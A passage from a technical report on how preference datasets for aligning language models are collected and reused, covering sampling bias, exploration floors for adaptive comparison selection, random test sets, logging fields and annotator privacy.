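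Filtering a balanced sample can make it unbalanced. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) kept only annotators with at least 20 responses, which left 2,387 people. This cutoff is sensible for estimating individual tastes, but it favours people with the time and patience for more tasks. Zhang and colleagues provide separate balanced subsets of 1,850 people who completed at least ten conversations, for reusers who need active annotators.

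### Who answered and what they were asked

Even a perfect sample of people can give a misleading answer if the prompts or responses are unsuitable. In the long-answer example from the start of the report, biases in the topics and in the annotators' tastes together produced an estimate of 62%, when the public's figure was 73%. Correcting only the topics raised the estimate to 83%, and correcting only the annotators' tastes would lower it to 52%. The two biases partly cancelled out in the raw data, so correcting just one can leave the estimate no better or make it much worse.

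A separate survey by Zhang and colleagues shows how the questions affect the results when the sample of people is good. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries, matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three came from a set the researchers had curated to cover both ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them. The fourth was the ordinary response from Llama 3.3 70B.

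One dimension runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise autonomy and diversity. Zhang and colleagues scored a survival response as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a self-expression one as 1. Llama's response usually leaned towards self-expression, so people often had two self-expression responses to choose from. Someone who picked at random among the three curated responses would score 0.5 on average. Adding a second self-expression response would raise that average to 0.625 without any change in the person's values. The survey results also moved towards self-expression when the researchers included Llama's response.

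Their main analysis therefore excludes every case in which someone chose Llama's response. These cases made up 61% of choices in the US and 35% in India. Excluding them balances the options but may overcorrect, because people who like self-expression responses probably chose Llama's more often and so had more of their choices excluded. Each version of the analysis measures preference relative to a particular set of responses, so the definition of the target has to include that set.

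Some preferences can't appear in the data because annotators were never offered the relevant response. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values. Asking the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this figure to 60%. Community Alignment uses this method, which the researchers call negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely.

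To test the method, they had GPT-4o pick the more traditional response to PRISM prompts and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the choices with DPO. GPT-4o then judged the trained model more traditional than the original in 49% of comparisons when the training responses were ordinary samples from one model, 56% when they were PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and 81% when they were deliberately diverse. The experiment shows that diverse responses make a preference easier to learn. It doesn't measure how many people hold that preference, because GPT-4o made all the judgments.

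Deliberately diversifying the responses also makes it harder to estimate what a population prefers. Community Alignment can show that people choose a traditional answer when they have the option, but its responses are more varied than those a chatbot would normally give. How often people chose a traditional answer therefore doesn't show how often they would prefer one to a normal answer. The opening turns are more useful for estimating this because, unlike the later turns, they include an ordinary Llama response.

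Reusers can also introduce bias when they convert choices among four responses into pairs. Suppose 100 people who represent the population perfectly see one concise response and three equally good detailed ones. As before, 48 choose the concise response and 52 choose a detailed one. In their training experiments, Zhang and colleagues recorded the chosen response as beating each of the other three. Doing so here would give the concise response 144 wins over detailed ones and only 52 losses, a win rate of 73%. The reuser can recover the correct 48% by giving each person's comparisons between concise and detailed responses a total weight of one.

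## Collecting preference data that others can reuse

Reusers can reweight, post-stratify and convert the data they have, but they can't recover a selection probability that nobody logged or a comparison that the selection rule never chose. The collector can supply both, often with little extra effort. A natural order is to name the likely reuses, define what the rule may choose from, mix in some random choices, set aside a random test set, log every choice, and publish the log.

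### Reuses, candidates and annotators

Collectors can anticipate some reuses of their data, though not all. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors compare anonymous models. The team surveyed people who had requested the site's data. Of the 25 who replied, 32% mostly used it to train models, 24% for research and 20% for evaluation. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a public dataset should serve more than one purpose.

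How the data will be reused determines what it must include. A ranking needs votes on every pair of models, a reward model needs examples of every kind of prompt and response it will have to score, and an estimate of a population's preferences needs votes from every group of people in it.

The collector should then record the candidate pool in detail, including any excluded pairs and the dates when models join or leave. Arena promises in its policy that at least 20% of its comparisons will be between two public models, but this minimum applies to the whole category, so any one pair could still have almost no chance of selection.

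For annotators, the equivalent of the pool is a frame, which lists the people the rule could ask and gives the size of each group. A site that relies on volunteers has no frame, but it could recruit a few hundred people from a known population and give them the same randomly chosen comparisons as its visitors. Comparing the two groups' answers would show how far the volunteers' preferences differ from that population's.

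When a designer sets the selection probabilities and a random draw makes the choice, the choice also can't depend on anything unrecorded that affects the outcome, as *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out. This protection is missing when Compar:IA lets some visitors pick the two models themselves, because they may pick ones whose answers they expect to like.

### The exploration floor

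An exploration floor is a minimum selection probability for every candidate. The simplest way to create one is to choose uniformly at random some of the time and follow the adaptive rule otherwise. Sargent and colleagues use a formula equivalent to

selection probability = ε/K + (1 − ε) × (probability under the adaptive rule)

where ε is the share of random choices and K is the number of candidates.

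This works even with a deterministic rule. In the earlier four-response example, DeltaUCB always picked A and D. If 10% of choices were random, it would pick that pair with probability 91.7% and each of the other five pairs with probability 1.7%, so someone reusing the data could apply inverse-probability weights.

Ten models make 45 pairs. If 10% of choices are uniform, a pair that the adaptive rule never favours has a selection probability of 0.1/45, or 0.22%, and gets about 22 votes in 10,000. Its probability under uniform sampling would be 1/45, so its weight relative to uniform sampling is (1/45) / (0.1/45) = 10. This is the largest possible weight, because no pair can have a lower selection probability. In general, if a fraction ε of choices is uniform over K pairs, the largest possible weight is 1/ε and each pair's expected share of the votes is at least ε/K.

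The table shows how these figures change with ε. Its last two columns assume that the rule spreads the remaining votes evenly over the ten pairs among a fixed top five. The effective votes are for a target that weights all 45 pairs equally.

| Random choices | Votes on a pair the rule never favours | Largest weight | Effective votes, all pairs | Votes on each favoured pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
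| 2% | 4 | 50 | 260 | 984 |
| 10% | 22 | 10 | 1,300 | 922 |
| 30% | 67 | 3.3 | 3,800 | 767 |

Raising the random share from 2% to 10% makes the data about five times as informative about the full set of pairs and widens the confidence intervals for the favoured pairs by only 3%. Raising it from 10% to 30% triples the information but widens those intervals by another 10%. At 2%, there is also about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the 35 neglected pairs gets no votes.

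Adding models reduces the number of votes per pair but doesn't change the largest weight. With 30 models and 435 pairs, making 10% of choices at random would give a neglected pair only about two of every 10,000 votes. Those 1,000 random comparisons would still include each model about 67 times, so in a large pool it is easier to guarantee enough votes for each model than for each pair.

If the rule also chooses annotators, the collector should use a single random draw to decide whether to choose both the pair and the annotator uniformly at random. If they are chosen this way 10% of the time, weights cannot exceed 10. With separate 10% draws for the pair and the annotator, the probability of a given combination can fall to 1% of its value under uniform sampling, so weights can reach 100.

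### Why the floor can't fall to zero

If a collector phases out random choices once the ranking looks settled, a pair's selection probability may fall towards zero. Sargent and colleagues' theorem implies that no regular estimator of that pair's win rate can then improve at the usual rate. The theorem assumes that the win rate is the same for every prompt and is neither 0 nor 100%.

This is because votes on the pair accumulate too slowly. With a constant floor of 0.22%, going from 10,000 rounds to 40,000 raises the pair's votes from 22 to 89 and halves the error. If the probability instead falls as one over the square root of the round number, the votes rise only from about 200 to 400 and the error falls by 29%, so the estimate still converges, but more slowly.

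An estimator is "regular" if it behaves stably when the true win rate changes slightly. This excludes rules such as always guessing 50%, which has no error when the true win rate is 50%.

A language model judge could remove the need for human votes only if it predicted every individual vote correctly. The human votes would then cancel out of Sargent and colleagues' equation, and random sampling could stop. No judge can predict every vote, because the same person doesn't reliably give the same answer when asked again.

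A good judge allows a lower floor. If the judge explains half of the variation in the votes, the collector can roughly halve the floor and keep the same precision. In Sargent and colleagues' procedure, the collector picks a floor that would be acceptable without a judge and calculates the worst-case variance at that floor. As votes arrive, the system estimates how much lower the floor could go before the variance with the judge reaches that worst-case value. A fixed lower limit keeps the probability above zero.

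They tested the procedure on four simulated models with real prices, from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens. The adaptive part always chose the two cheapest models. Each run had 5,000 comparisons, and the researchers varied how closely the judge's predictions followed the true preference probabilities.

| Correlation of judge with true probabilities | Cost saved |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
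| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

Precision was at least as good as without the judge in every case. But the savings shrink quickly as the judge gets worse, and they depend on the prices. A random pair costs about $21.60 per million tokens on average and the cheapest pair 23 cents, so the tenth of pairs chosen at random accounts for about 90% of the bill. The calculation leaves out payments to annotators. If they earn 67 cents per judgment, generating a random pair of 1,000-token responses adds only about 2 cents. Cheaper responses would then hardly change the total, so the procedure is most useful for sites with unpaid voters.

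A floor that suits the collector may also be too low for reusers. The procedure relies on one judge and one target, and the same judge might predict votes much less accurately on other prompts, such as medical ones. A collector who lowers the floor should publish the judge's predictions with the votes.

### When random choices are worth their cost

Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, released a week of recommendations from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN. In the main campaign, about 10% of the records came from random recommendations and the rest from Thompson sampling. Shoppers clicked on 0.35% of the random recommendations and 0.50% of those chosen by Thompson sampling, so using random recommendations lost the site about 3% of its clicks. But it also lets researchers test their methods, because they can use the Thompson sampling records to predict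 how random recommendations would perform, then compare the prediction with the random records.

For most public preference datasets, choosing around 10% of comparisons at random seems a good tradeoff. In the ten-model example, this widened the intervals for favoured pairs by only 4% compared with no random choices. In Sargent and colleagues' simulations, it was enough for weighted intervals to reach nearly their stated coverage. Their policy for finding the best model also made a tenth of its choices at random and still beat uniform sampling.

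Pure adaptive selection is reasonable when the data will serve only one purpose. A team that trains a single reward model, tests it on separately collected data and never publishes the comparisons just needs the training set that works best. The savings found by Melikidze and colleagues suggest that this may well be an adaptive one. A team choosing which of five system prompts to deploy may also not care how far behind the worst one is.

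Random comparisons are also less necessary when labels cost almost nothing. Melikidze and colleagues' release includes all thirty responses to each prompt and a language model's ratings of them, so anyone can draw random pairs later and label them from those ratings. Doing the same with human annotators would require judgments on far more responses than the selected pairs contain.

Even a team with only one purpose for its data might prefer a randomised rule to a deterministic one if both work about equally well. DRTS and DeltaUCB produced similar chatbots under DPO, but a reuser can reweight only the data from DRTS. DRTS still gives some pairs almost no chance of being selected, so it doesn't replace a floor on selection probabilities.

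### A random test set

The random comparisons in the training data can't also serve as a fair test, because the acquisition model and its successors learn from them. The collector should keep a separate test set, drawn at random from the prompts, responses and annotators in the target, and never use its judgments to train a model or guide selection. All comparisons that share a prompt should go in the same set. Otherwise, a model could learn test answers from the training data.

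A simple method is to send some of the randomly chosen comparisons to the reserve throughout the collection. If a project collects 60,000 comparisons and chooses 10% of them at random, setting aside a third of the random ones gives a reserve of 2,000. If a reward model gets about 75% of the reserve right, the standard error of that accuracy is about one percentage point. Setting aside the reserve lowers the random share of the remaining data from 10% to 6.9%, which raises the largest possible weight from 10 to 14.5. A reserve drawn only at the start would need less bookkeeping but would miss any models or kinds of prompt that arrive later.

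At 67 cents per judgment, 2,000 test comparisons cost $1,340. Having a different annotator judge each comparison again would double the cost and let anyone reusing the data measure how often annotators disagree on comparisons that were not selected adaptively.

### The release record

A reuser needs the following for each comparison.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Selection probability | The chance, at the moment of choice, of this prompt, pair and annotator together |
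| Type of choice | Random, adaptive, or made by the user |
| Rule and model version | The code, settings and random seed, and the saved acquisition model for that batch |
| Rejected candidates | The other prompts, responses and annotators available, with their predicted scores |
| Order | The batch number, and the position within a user's session |
| Annotator | A stable random code, group membership, and how the rule assigned the task, including refusals |
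| Judgment | The original score or tie, before anyone averages or discards it |
| Later filtering | The reason for each removal, and which rows it affected |
| Licence | What the reuser may do with the prompt and each response |

The selection probability must account for every way the procedure could have chosen the pair. Even if the system chose a pair at random, its probability is the total from the formula above, because the adaptive rule could have picked it too. A separate field should record whether the choice was random or adaptive, so that others can analyse the random comparisons alone. Probabilities also need enough decimal places, because 0.002 becomes zero when rounded to two.

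Some selection rules have no simple formula for their selection probabilities. Saito and colleagues estimated these probabilities by replaying the rule with the settings in use at the time. Errors in the replay matter less with an exploration floor, because the random part of the probability is known exactly and the weights can't exceed their limit.

Before publishing the log, the collector can check that the weights relative to uniform sampling average about 1. If the average is clearly different, some recorded probabilities are wrong. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which released an earlier dataset with logged probabilities, also recommends sanity checks on such data.

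### What current datasets release

Saito and colleagues' dataset comes closest to this record. It includes selection probabilities, the code for both rules and a log collected under random selection, but it records clicks on clothes rather than preference judgments. Public preference datasets typically have only some of the fields.

Melikidze and colleagues name the selection rule for each ActiveUltraFeedback dataset and list licences for every prompt and response. The thirty candidates are also available, so a reuser can see exactly which ones each rule left out. But the listed fields don't include the selection probability, the order of collection or the version of the acquisition model, so a reuser can't reproduce a particular choice made by DRTS.

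LMArena (2025) lists a session code and each vote's position in its session for its file of about 140,000 votes, but not the selection probabilities or the sampling rule. Position matters because, after a vote, the site draws two new models and gives both of them the winning response as context for the next question. Earlier judgments therefore influence later comparisons even if the site draws the models at random. Including the later votes lowered the score of every Gemini model. Anyone reusing the data can avoid this effect by keeping only the first vote in each session, which leaves about 70% of the votes.

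Recording how each pair of models was chosen can let other researchers check whether selection affects their results. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) used a compar:IA release with this information to study how formatting relates to winning. About 72% of the votes were on random pairs and 19% on pairs that users had picked, with the rest from modes that limit or match models by size. Repeating the analysis on 98,306 random-pair votes barely changed the increase in the odds of winning associated with more bold text, from 19.0% to 20.2%. The increase associated with longer answers fell from 8.3% to 5.0%, so the result for length depends more on how the pairs were chosen.

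Some preference datasets lack annotator codes, which show which judgments came from the same person. Zhang and colleagues note that PRISM and their own Community Alignment data provide this information, while HH, a widely used dataset with 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, does not. Arena's 2023 release, LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations*, included an anonymised user code, but the fields listed for the 2025 file include a session code but no user code.

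### Annotator privacy

Leaving out user codes helps protect privacy, because a random code hides a person's name but still links everything they wrote. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a language model agent web access and summaries of what 338 users had posted on the forum Hacker News, with direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of its guesses were right. These users had publicly linked their real identities to their accounts, so they were probably easier to find than most people. But the agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their use of AI. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

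*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025), by contrast, argues that releasing individual annotations with random codes usually carries little risk. This claim is about annotations from professionals who consented to take part, with only loose links to dates and institutions. The two positions are compatible because the risk depends mostly on what annotators write. Someone who only chooses between responses to supplied prompts reveals far less than someone who asks a chatbot about their job, health and family.

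The public file can therefore use one stable code per person for supplied prompts, but a new code for each session for prompts that people write themselves, with the stable codes available only to approved researchers. Written explanations of choices need the same caution as prompts that people write themselves.

Other fields can be less precise with little loss of useful information. A batch number shows the order of collection as well as an exact time does, and is harder to match with a person's activity elsewhere. The joint selection probability is enough for weighting, so the dataset need not include the rule's estimate of each person's reliability, which would become a public assessment of their work if someone identified them. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgments about faces, replaced workers' platform codes with random ones and published their demographic details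 with their consent.

Compar:IA gives more weight to privacy. It requires no account and keeps only short-term session codes. A language model screens each conversation for personal data, and the public release omits any conversation that contains some, along with its votes. This removes about 5% of conversations. One drawback is that the release has no user code, so, as Zilinskas and colleagues point out, nobody can test whether votes from the same user resemble each other. Termignon and colleagues also report heavy use in schools and universities, where one class might supply many similar votes.

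The screening may also skew the results. Suppose it removes 5% of all conversations but 30% of those about health, and one model's win rate, both overall and on health, is 20 points higher in the removed conversations than in the rest. The published win rate would be 1 point too low overall and 6 points too low on health. The site could delete the text but keep the vote, the topic and the model names, which would preserve the ranking data at much less risk to the user.

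Removing every link between people and their answers also prevents them from withdrawing those answers later. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting annotators' work, includes an example of a project that could not offer withdrawal for this reason. A collector who keeps a private key linking people to codes can honour withdrawal requests. Withdrawals also filter the data, so each new version of the dataset should state how many judgments have been withdrawn.
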